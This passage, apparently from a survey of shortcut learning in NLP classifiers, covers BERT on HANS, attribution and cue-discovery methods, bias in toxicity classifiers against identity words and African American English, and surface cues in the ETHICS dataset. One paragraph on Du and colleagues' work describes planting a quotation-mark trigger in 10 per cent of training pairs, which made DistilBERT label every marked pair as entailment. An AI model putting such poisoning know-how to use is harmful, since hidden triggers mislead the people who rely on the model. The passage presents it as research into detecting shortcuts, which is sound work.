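McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure mainly to the training data. BERT did not learn that "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor", although earlier work had shown that it could tell subjects from objects well enough to get verb agreement right. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS.

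BERT could have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates missing from training. BERT did well on several of the missing ones but scored zero on others, including valid inferences from passive sentences. The training data still contained invalid inferences from passives, and BERT had apparently learned to reject all inferences from passives. Retraining on a challenge set can thus replace a broad shortcut with a narrower one. On another research group's sentences about comparisons, such as which animal is nastier, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailments from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

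### Later models on the same task

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa on HANS again in 2026, with three training runs of each. These are the average scores on the pairs where the heuristics fail:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| RoBERTa | 81% | 30% | 41% |

RoBERTa mostly no longer relies on the first heuristic, but it still relies on the other two. BERT's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10 points for lexical overlap, although their MNLI scores were almost identical. A single trained model therefore doesn't reliably show what an architecture will learn from a corpus.

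A different score on HANS can also reflect a different bias. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way classified 94.7 per cent of HANS pairs as entailment. Adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the text pushed the models strongly towards non-entailment, even for pairs with high overlap, but did not improve their generalisation.

Large language models can do the task from a prompt, without being trained on MNLI for it. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) ran a suite of shortcut tests on such models and found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt did not remove their shortcuts. The paper suggests that asking for step-by-step reasoning may work better.

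*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) instead deletes all the nouns or all the verbs from the sentence pairs and measures what share of a model's accuracy above chance remains. The table gives the results for MNLI.

| Model | Accuracy, full text | Share kept without nouns | Share kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 87.8% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
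| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

It is hard to judge whether one sentence follows from another when neither has any nouns, so a classifier that keeps 72 per cent of its advantage probably uses cues in the remaining words. RoBERTa's lead is consistent with models learning MNLI's artefacts when trained on it. But on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19 per cent without nouns and GPT-4o kept 48 per cent, so prompted models are not always less dependent on the remaining words. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, since a negation or an adjective can sometimes determine how the sentences are related.

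Prompted models tend to default to one answer when the text stops making sense, and the paper corrects for this. Without the correction, the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept without nouns would have been 22 per cent.

### Integrated gradients compared with word counts

Challenge sets can show that a classifier follows a rule, but only if someone has already thought of that rule. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) looked for reliance on individual words without choosing the words in advance. They ranked words in the training data by how strongly they were linked to each label, then used integrated gradients to test whether the classifier relied more on words near the top of the ranking.

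Their statistic is local mutual information. For a word w and a label y,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w)/p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is the share of the corpus's words that are occurrences of w in examples with label y. The logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of the label, and multiplying by p(w, y) gives more weight to common words. In a corpus of a million words with three equally common labels, if "nobody" occurs 50 times, always in contradictions, its LMI is 0.00005 × ln 3, or about 0.00005. If "no" occurs 3,000 times, 70 per cent in contradictions, its LMI is 0.0021 × ln 2.1, or about 0.0016. "No" therefore ranks far higher, although it predicts contradiction less reliably.

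Du and colleagues call the top 5 per cent of words the head of the distribution, which consists largely of function words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They scored the words of every training example with integrated gradients and checked whether the highest-scored words belonged to the head. In MNLI, the head contained the highest-scored word in 25.3 per cent of examples and at least one of the top three in 66.0 per cent. For FEVER, a corpus of claims to check against evidence, the figures were 10.8 and 31.4 per cent.

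They take this as a strong preference for shortcut words, but the percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Function words and punctuation make up much of any English text, so a random word would often belong to the head too. The evidence would be stronger if the percentages were clearly higher than the rate for random words.

In MNLI, the top-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 75.8 per cent of entailments, 94.6 per cent of contradictions and 96.3 per cent of neutral pairs. This fits the results of the hypothesis-only baselines, although a high score for a word in the hypothesis does not mean that the premise had no effect.

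The attribution scores may also be unreliable because Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients only to the last part of the network, which receives one vector per token from BERT. BERT has already mixed information from the whole pair into each vector, so a high score for the position of "only" could reflect words elsewhere in the text. They also used a baseline of zeros. With that baseline, integrated gradients often missed planted cues in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, though those tests ran the method through the whole network.

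Their planted shortcut gives firmer evidence. They put an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10 per cent of the entailment pairs, then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It scored 82.0 per cent on ordinary MNLI pairs, almost the same as without the mark. When they added the mark to every pair in the hard test set, the model labelled them all entailments, regardless of the text.

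Du and colleagues also compared each finished model with its state after the first pass through the data. They classed an example as a likely shortcut case if its top words belonged to the head or if its word scores had hardly changed since the first pass. When a model trained on these examples first, its accuracy rose quickly, then fell for a while during training on the harder half. This matches the order of learning that LaBonte and Muthukumar derived for a much simpler network.

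To fix this, they trained a second model to be less confident on examples with a high shortcut rating. BERT's HANS score rose from 52.2 to 58.0 per cent, and its MNLI score did not fall. When they shuffled the ratings randomly, HANS still rose to 55.3 per cent, so about half of the gain came from lower confidence in general. But on the hard MNLI pairs, the real ratings raised the score by 1.7 points, while the shuffled ones lowered it by the same amount, which suggests that the ratings contain some information about shortcuts.

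### Candidate cues written as executable tests

Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, searches for cues that word counts can't capture, such as how the two sentences compare in length. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. A program can then check the whole corpus for the pattern and later confirm that an edit has removed it.

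The model proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 pairs. After a second language model checked the code and the pipeline merged duplicates, 172 remained. The pipeline then uses an odds ratio to measure how strongly each pattern is linked to each label. If 60 of 100 pairs with a pattern are contradictions, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 30 of 100 pairs without it are contradictions, the odds are 0.43, and the ratio is 3.5. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in one part of the data, after a correction for the number of tests, and again in a part set aside for replication. The pipeline ranks the remaining patterns by the strength of the link, how often they occur and how reliably they predict the label. It then drops near-copies and keeps ten.

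The remaining steps test the trained classifier. A screening test uses pairs in which the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent. Next, for counterfactual removal, GPT-4o rewrites the text to remove the pattern and may not simply substitute a synonym. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second language model labels the new pair without being given the intended answer. A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

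Five of the ten cues show the range of results:

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's pairs | Fall in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share over half their words | entailment | 3.2 | 39% | 13.2 points | both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 32% | 7.9 points | both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 9% | 11.1 points | both models |
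| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 4% | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 1% | 7.4 points | neither |

The pipeline thus rediscovered word overlap, negation and length without any instruction to look for them. Among these five cues, the three with the lowest odds ratios influenced BERT the most, probably because they are much more common.

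Whether the models use the cue in the last row remains open. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for some confirmed cues, but the test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to rule out chance. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the cue, though they calculate that a test of that size would detect such an effect about one time in three.

A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited MNLI pairs kept their label under a strict reading. The errors mainly came from edits that softened the wording, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

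### Sentiment words and an empty result

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on the film reviews of SST-2 and IMDB, where it should not confirm any patterns. It found ten patterns in each corpus, all lists of evaluative words such as "stupid" and "terrible" or "superb" and "excellent". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test. None passed, and the average change in probability was below one percentage point in both corpora. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that sentiment words express the label itself, whereas overlap and negation are incidental to whether one sentence follows from another.

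The explanation is reasonable, but the result does not show that BERT ignores "terrible". An edited review has to remain negative, so it must still contain some negative language, and a long review usually has plenty. If a classifier responds to any of several negative words, removing one list of them will hardly change its prediction. Single-word deletion has the same problem with redundant cues.

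The empty result also does not show that a classifier of film reviews has no shortcuts, because it applies only to the patterns that the pipeline tested. Ebert and colleagues had found that BERT gave high scores to the numerical ratings in some IMDB reviews, and none of UNMASK's ten patterns for that corpus involves such ratings.

### Using the cues to repair a classifier

Cues written as code can also help to retrain the model. The most successful method on MNLI was a product of experts. It trains a small model whose only input is whether each cue is present, and combines its predictions with the main model's. The main model then gains little by learning what the cues already predict, and it makes predictions alone at test time. The best version also gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label.

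This raised BERT's overall HANS score from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent and lowered its MNLI score by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa, which had less room to improve, went from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent. On the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 10 to 55 per cent, with large differences between runs. On the corresponding subsequence pairs it reached only 19 per cent, so BERT still relies on the shortcut.

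A simpler search provided most of the benefit. With the basic product of experts, BERT reached 60.5 per cent on HANS using the ten single words most closely associated with the labels, and 63.8 per cent using UNMASK's cues. UNMASK's advantage was larger on lexical overlap, at 54 against 40 per cent, as expected given that no single word can express overlap. The best repair also depends on the task, and a different method worked best on toxic comments.

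Ravuru and Srivastava state two main limits. The pipeline can only find patterns that code can check, so it can't find shortcuts based on topic or style. Editing a sentence to remove a cue also changes other things in the sentence, so some of the measured effect may come from those changes.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports another difficulty with repairs that rely on rewriting. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs according to instructions, including one to increase word overlap, and the rewrites changed the intended features. The repaired classifiers changed their answers less often when a pair was rewritten, and they did as well as before on ordinary test pairs. But at most 2.1 per cent of the accepted rewrites were pairs like those in HANS, with complete overlap and no entailment. The rewriting increased overlap but supplied few examples showing that overlap does not guarantee entailment.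 Contrast sets, which consist of small edits that change the correct label, are meant to supply such examples.

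## Comments called toxic for the group they mention

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find rude or abusive comments. Early versions of a classifier built at Jigsaw, an Alphabet company, gave very high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. "Gay" occurred in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments.

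These two figures show how strongly the word predicted the label. In the test set, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, toxic comments containing "gay" made up 0.096 × 3 per cent, or 0.29 per cent, of the corpus. Since 0.5 per cent of all comments contained the word, about 58 per cent of those comments were toxic. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for other words. These estimates are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

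| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that treats "gay" as evidence of toxicity will therefore do better on this corpus, including on held-out comments. The word is not abusive, but the corpus has too few comments that use it neutrally. Dixon and colleagues note that their networks could have used the word's context, but that training on so few neutral examples did not force them to.

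### Template sentences and added examples

To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues put many identity words into the same sentence templates. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [group]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every word appeared in the same contexts, so any difference in error rates between words came from the words themselves.

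They calculated the false positive rate for each word, FPRₜ, and for the whole set, FPR, and added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A classifier that treats all the words alike scores 0. AUC is less suitable for this purpose. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that inflates the scores of all comments containing "short", but not of those containing "tall" or "average". Among the comments containing any one of these words, the toxic ones still mostly score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for each word. The AUC for all the comments together is only 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic comments with the other words.

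To fix the problem, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They assumed that published articles were not toxic, and people who labelled 1,000 of the passages agreed for 99.5 per cent of them. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to that of the whole corpus. By the figures above, "gay" would need about 3,200 passages. They also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and the networks were sensitive to length. They trained a control model with the same number of random passages added instead. The AUC values in the table are averages over ten training runs.

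| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
| With balancing passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

The sums are too large for a single model, since each of the roughly 50 words can contribute at most 1. They presumably cover all ten runs, in which case the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The repair removed only about 30 per cent of the difference between words. The control shows that the improvement did not come merely from more text. The three models were almost indistinguishable on ordinary comments, so an in-distribution test would have given no reason to prefer the repaired one.

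*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) tested for the same fault by changing one word in a sentence. Toxicity classifiers labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

### Dialect and the annotators' labels

Adding harmless examples works only if the labels are correct. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that labels in two large Twitter corpora were related to dialect. Jigsaw's public toxicity tool scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

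Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. In one corpus of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". The corpus's creators had searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and 77 per cent of the tweets were labelled offensive, so the corpus contained few harmless uses of the same vocabulary.

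A classifier trained on this corpus marked 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on the tweets in African American English, at 94.3 against 87.5 per cent, because so many of them were labelled offensive that a classifier could score well by overusing that label. On a separate collection of tweets from people who had reported their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

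Sap and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets as inoffensive (0), possibly offensive (0.5) or offensive (1). When they asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, the average rating was 0.55. It fell to 0.44 both among workers who were told the tweet's likely dialect and among those asked to consider the author's likely race. About 75 per cent of the workers were white, so other groups might respond differently. But the experiment shows that some of the original labels depended on what the annotators knew. If a held-out test set were labelled by the same procedure, a classifier that reproduced those labels would be scored as correct.

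### Comparing a word's importance across corpora

Dixon and colleagues chose the identity words by hand. Attribution can produce a list of influential words without this step, but the list for a toxicity classifier may include both "idiot" and "gay". A further step is needed to separate words that express toxicity from words that merely appear in comments labeled toxic.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to automate this by comparing corpora. They worked on the sentiment of reviews, not on toxicity. For each word, they averaged the attention that BERT's last layer paid to it when forming the vector used for classification, with adjustments for the model's confidence and for rare words. They ran the same model on two corpora, A and B, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and ranked words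 by the difference:

difference for word t = importance of t in A − importance of t in B

"Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, so its importance differs little between them. "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews, so it is a suspected shortcut. However, comparing restaurant reviews with film reviews also makes "delicious" a suspected shortcut, even though it expresses an opinion.

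To avoid mistaking such words for shortcuts, Wang and colleagues replaced each suspected word with synonyms or related words and measured the change in accuracy. A model that relies on the meaning of "delicious" should treat a synonym the same way. In a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that the model had attached a sentiment to the word "bread" itself.

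Crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they judged spurious after each stage.

| Reviews | Attention alone | After comparing corpora | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

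For films, substitution accounted for most of the improvement, but two thirds of the final list were still words that the workers considered genuine. The kitchen list was mostly spurious from the start, with brands such as Cuisinart and Pyrex near the top. The workers judged only what the words mean, so their judgements don't confirm that the model relied on those words. Replacing attention with integrated gradients gave similar results on films and Yelp.

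Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The training data contained few female surgeons or male physicians, to encourage a shortcut based on gender. Six of the top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.". When they hid the spurious words during training, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5 to 92.4 per cent. Accuracy for men also fell, from 94.0 to 93.3 per cent.

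Comparing corpora can reveal a spurious correlation only if at least one corpus lacks it. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this is rarely true when the corpora share an annotation procedure. In toxicity data, for example, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic bias against African American English in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. A word that is misleading in every corpus differs little between corpora, just as "great" does, so the method would treat it as genuine.

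Substitution may not catch this fault either. Replacing "gay" with "homosexual" would probably leave a biased classifier's predictions unchanged, because both words were common in abusive comments. Garg and colleagues exposed the fault by replacing "gay" with "straight", which refers to a different group. Wang and colleagues' replacements for "Spielberg" similarly included the names of other directors. Choosing a replacement therefore requires knowing which differences in meaning should not affect the label.

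### Tracing a prediction to words in the training data

Another way to judge a word is to look at the training examples from which the model learned to use it. Instance attribution scores each training example by its influence on a particular prediction. Some versions estimate how the prediction would change if the example had more weight in training, while others measure how similar the model's internal vectors are for the example and the text being classified. The scores apply to whole texts, so a reader still has to guess what made an example influential.

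*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combined this with word attribution. One version of the method takes the gradient of I(t, i), the influence of training example i on the prediction for text t, with respect to the words of example i. A large gradient marks a word that helped make the example influential.

The paper illustrates this with a classifier that wrongly calls "yo! that's sick" toxic. Ordinary word scores may highlight several parts of the message, including "yo". Instance attribution may retrieve the toxic training example "shut up!", but a reader would assume that the words "shut up" explain its influence. The combined method highlights the exclamation mark in "shut up!", which both texts contain.

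They tested a known shortcut on 100 IMDB film reviews that contained a numerical rating. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed 34 per cent of BERT's predictions, so the model did use the ratings. They then checked how often a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. They also tested word overlap on 1,000 pairs from HANS by checking whether the top word in a retrieved training pair occurred in both of its sentences.

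| Method | Ratings in IMDB | Word overlap in HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradients alone | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients alone | 78% | not applicable |
| Influence of training examples alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Influence with gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Similarity with gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |

Ordinary word attribution can't reveal overlap in HANS, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Looking back at the training pairs solves this problem, since many of them contain words that don't overlap. But no combination was best on both tests, and the one that did best on overlap found fewer ratings than integrated gradients alone. Someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have difficulty choosing a method.

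Pezeshkpour and colleagues also applied the approach to the corpus of 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues had studied. After they excluded known hate-speech terms, the top tokens for misclassified tweets were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Hiding "white" changed the prediction for 33.3 per cent of the tweets that contained it, compared with 13.6 per cent for "you", 7.6 per cent for "!" and 1.8 per cent for a random token. The classifier evidently responds to these tokens, but they aren't all equally spurious. "White" and "trash" probably come from the insult "white trash", and the two words together are genuine evidence of abuse.

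The method needs a set of test texts in which the shortcut causes problems. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building this set the biggest challenge. A random sample may contain few such texts.

### Why an average accuracy of 92.6 per cent hid the problem

CivilComments is a corpus of 450,000 comments on online articles, with labels for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white. In the version from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face unfamiliar data, researchers divide the comments about each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier handles worst:

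worst-group accuracy = min over the 16 groups of (correct predictions in the group / comments in the group)

When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on this corpus in the ordinary way, its accuracy was 92.6 per cent on average but 59.0 per cent on the worst group. The average counts every comment equally, so small groups hardly affect it. If a group contains 1 per cent of the comments, a fall in its accuracy from 93 to 59 per cent lowers the average by a third of a point. Counting each of the 16 groups equally gives an average of 77.7 per cent. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared several training methods on the same corpus, and ordinary training had both the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

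Ravuru and Srivastava looked for the cause with UNMASK, their pipeline in which a language model writes possible cues as code. Six of the ten cues it kept contained identity words. These covered six of the eight identities, all except male and female, although the pipeline had no access to the identity labels. The other four cues were terms for social issues such as racism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, so a developer who read only that list would have found no sign that the classifier had a problem with identity words.

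All ten cues passed the removal test on both BERT and RoBERTa. Removing the six identity cues lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points, again an upper bound on the effect of each cue. On BERT, only the interjections failed a stricter test that removed one cue at a time.

The insult cue had the largest effect, at 67 points, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava had taken the empty result on film reviews as a sign that their test rejects words that express the label. The result for insults counts against this interpretation. Removing a cue measures how much the classifier relies on it, but can't establish whether the cue is spurious.

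Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues to repair the classifier with a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022). The method retrains only the network's last layer, which turns the network's features into a label, on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. They built this set from equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without each cue. The table compares different sources of cues, each used for the same repair on BERT, with results averaged over three training runs.

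| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words that passed UNMASK's statistical checks | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's cues without those checks | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1 per cent. The difference is smaller than the variation between UNMASK's runs, so the automatic cues worked about as well as the hand labels, but not clearly better. RoBERTa improved from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent. Before the repair it did worse than BERT, although word overlap in sentence pairs had affected it much less, so a model that avoids one shortcut may be more prone to another.

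Even after the repair, BERT mislabelled 28 per cent of the comments in its worst group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the same repair method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They also found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

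Before the repair, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mentioned Christians. The 59.0 per cent therefore reflects toxic comments that the classifier missed, not harmless ones that it flagged. A worst-group figure alone doesn't show which kind of error a repair has reduced.

Ravuru and Srivastava report results by group for a different repair, the product of experts they had used on sentence pairs. With UNMASK's cues, this method was 0.1 to 6.1 points more accurate on each of the eight groups of non-toxic comments than it was on average with the three simpler sources of cues. The gains were largest for comments that mentioned black or LGBTQ people. But it was 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on each of the eight groups of toxic comments. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0 per cent with UNMASK's cues, which had done best with last-layer retraining, and 69.3 per cent with the ten associated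 words, all of them insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the pattern to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity. This would reduce false alarms on comments that mention a group but make the classifier miss more abuse aimed at that group. But raising the score at which a comment counts as toxic would produce the same pattern, even if the classifier relied on identity words as much as before. Comparing the methods at equal false positive rates would help distinguish these explanations.

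## Moral judgements learned from short scenarios

Unlike most abusive comments, a description of a wrong act may contain no abusive words. "I let myself into her flat while she was away" could describe a burglary or a favour. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts, to test whether language models could learn to judge such descriptions.

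| Part | Example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | "I kicked my dog" | whether the narrator clearly should not have done it |
| Virtue ethics | Eric closes the lift door on a man running towards it; "rude" | whether the trait fits |
| Deontology | a teacher says, "I should let students cheat on their tests" | whether the duty is reasonable |
| Justice | a claim that someone deserves something for a given reason | whether the claim is reasonable |
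| Utilitarianism | on a first date, the narrator's mother insists on text messages, or on coming along | which scenario is more pleasant |

### How crowdworkers wrote the scenarios

For the commonsense part, crowdworkers wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed. This produced about 10,000 short scenarios. Another 11,000 longer ones came from a Reddit forum where people describe a situation and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.

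In most parts of the dataset, scenarios with different labels had to have similar wording, to limit surface cues. In one virtue-ethics pair, a woman who received too much change either "knowingly left" or "instantly returned it". Words that appear in both versions, such as "change" and "clerk", don't help to distinguish the two.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used adversarial filtering, which removes examples that are easy for a model. They trained two small language models on 80 per cent of the candidate examples and measured the loss on the other 20 per cent. They repeated this with different splits to get losses for every candidate. The candidates with the highest average loss became a hard test set, and a sample of the rest became the ordinary test set.

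ETHICS is still homogeneous in one important way, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out moral dilemmas and wanted every verdict to be clear from the text. They treat "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone. A scenario that mentioned the rescue would probably pass the agreement check, but a worker asked for something clearly wrong has no reason to write one. If few workers wrote such exceptions, labelling every break-in as wrong would fit the data about as well as taking the narrator's reason into account.

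### Scores on the ordinary and hard tests

The table gives results from 2020 for the two parts in which guessing scores 50 per cent. "Word averaging" is a simple model that ignores word order. GPT-3, a large language model, had only a few worked examples in its prompt, while the other models trained on ETHICS.

| Model | Commonsense, ordinary | Commonsense, hard | Utilitarianism, ordinary | Utilitarianism, hard |
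|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 64.8% |

Across all five parts, the best model averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary tests and 47.9 per cent on the hard ones. Guessing would average only 24.2 per cent, because three parts count a group of related examples as correct only if the model gets every one right.

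Word averaging scored 44 per cent on the hard tests, which is worse than guessing, so the cues it had learned pointed to the wrong answer more often than to the right one. If filtering had only removed the useful cues, the score would have been about 50 per cent.

RoBERTa scored 27 points lower on the hard commonsense test than on the ordinary one, while GPT-3 scored 7 points lower. This is consistent with RoBERTa having learned cues specific to ETHICS, which GPT-3 had little chance to learn. But the two models used for filtering were smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the hard set contains examples that are especially difficult for that family. Filtering also widened the gap between the tests for every model by moving the hardest examples out of the ordinary test. Some examples may have had a high loss because they were mislabelled, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention an extra label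 check only for the ordinary set.

Small edits to a scenario provide more direct evidence of shortcuts. In one sentence, the narrator advises a woman called Lauren to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". BERT-base gave a 55 per cent probability that this was clearly wrong, but only 46 per cent when her name was Ruth. RoBERTa's pleasantness score for saving "1000" lives was 7.7. Adding a comma, to make "1,000", raised the score to 8.8, a larger change than the drop to 7.3 when the number was "10000".

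### The utilitarianism task re-examined

In the utilitarianism part, a model learns to give each scenario a score, U, for how pleasant it is. If people ranked scenario s₁ above scenario s₂, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the score of s₁ rises above that of s₂. Any feature that tends to differ between the better and the worse scenario can therefore reduce the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with pleasure.

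*Re-thinking the ETHICS utilitarianism task* found that the data had substantial overlap between the training and test items, a marked distribution shift between the two sets, and labels that often could not be reproduced. Overlap inflates the test score because the model can memorize the answers. A distribution shift usually lowers the score, and adversarial filtering creates such a shift on purpose. Unreliable labels limit the score that even a perfect judge of pleasantness could reach.

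In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) give some idea of where that ceiling might be. Both trained as academic philosophers, and they relabelled 100 random examples from each of three parts. They disagreed with the existing label on 19 per cent of the utilitarianism pairs, with a margin of error of about eight points. If the same rate held in the ordinary test set, someone who shared their judgements would score 81 per cent, about the same as ALBERT. The workers weren't necessarily wrong, since philosophers have no special authority on what most people find pleasant. But a model that scores much above 81 per cent may be learning how these workers answer rather than anything more general.

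Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also judged that 17 per cent of the utilitarianism pairs needed more context. In the deontology part, a model could answer 18 per cent of the prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible. These prompts don't test moral reasoning, even if the model answers them for a good reason.

*Re-thinking the ETHICS utilitarianism task* also applied SHAP to trained models and found that they were sensitive to sentence length and to ungrammatical repetition of words. SHAP can reveal the influence of length indirectly, because adding or removing a word also changes the length. If a model gives longer texts lower scores, even neutral words such as "the" will tend to receive negative values. Repetition is easier to interpret, because an accidental second "the" doesn't change what happened in the scenario, so any change in the score must come from the form of the sentence.

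A model that compared the two scenarios directly, instead of scoring each separately, did better on a hard subset of the data.

### GPT-3 with random labels

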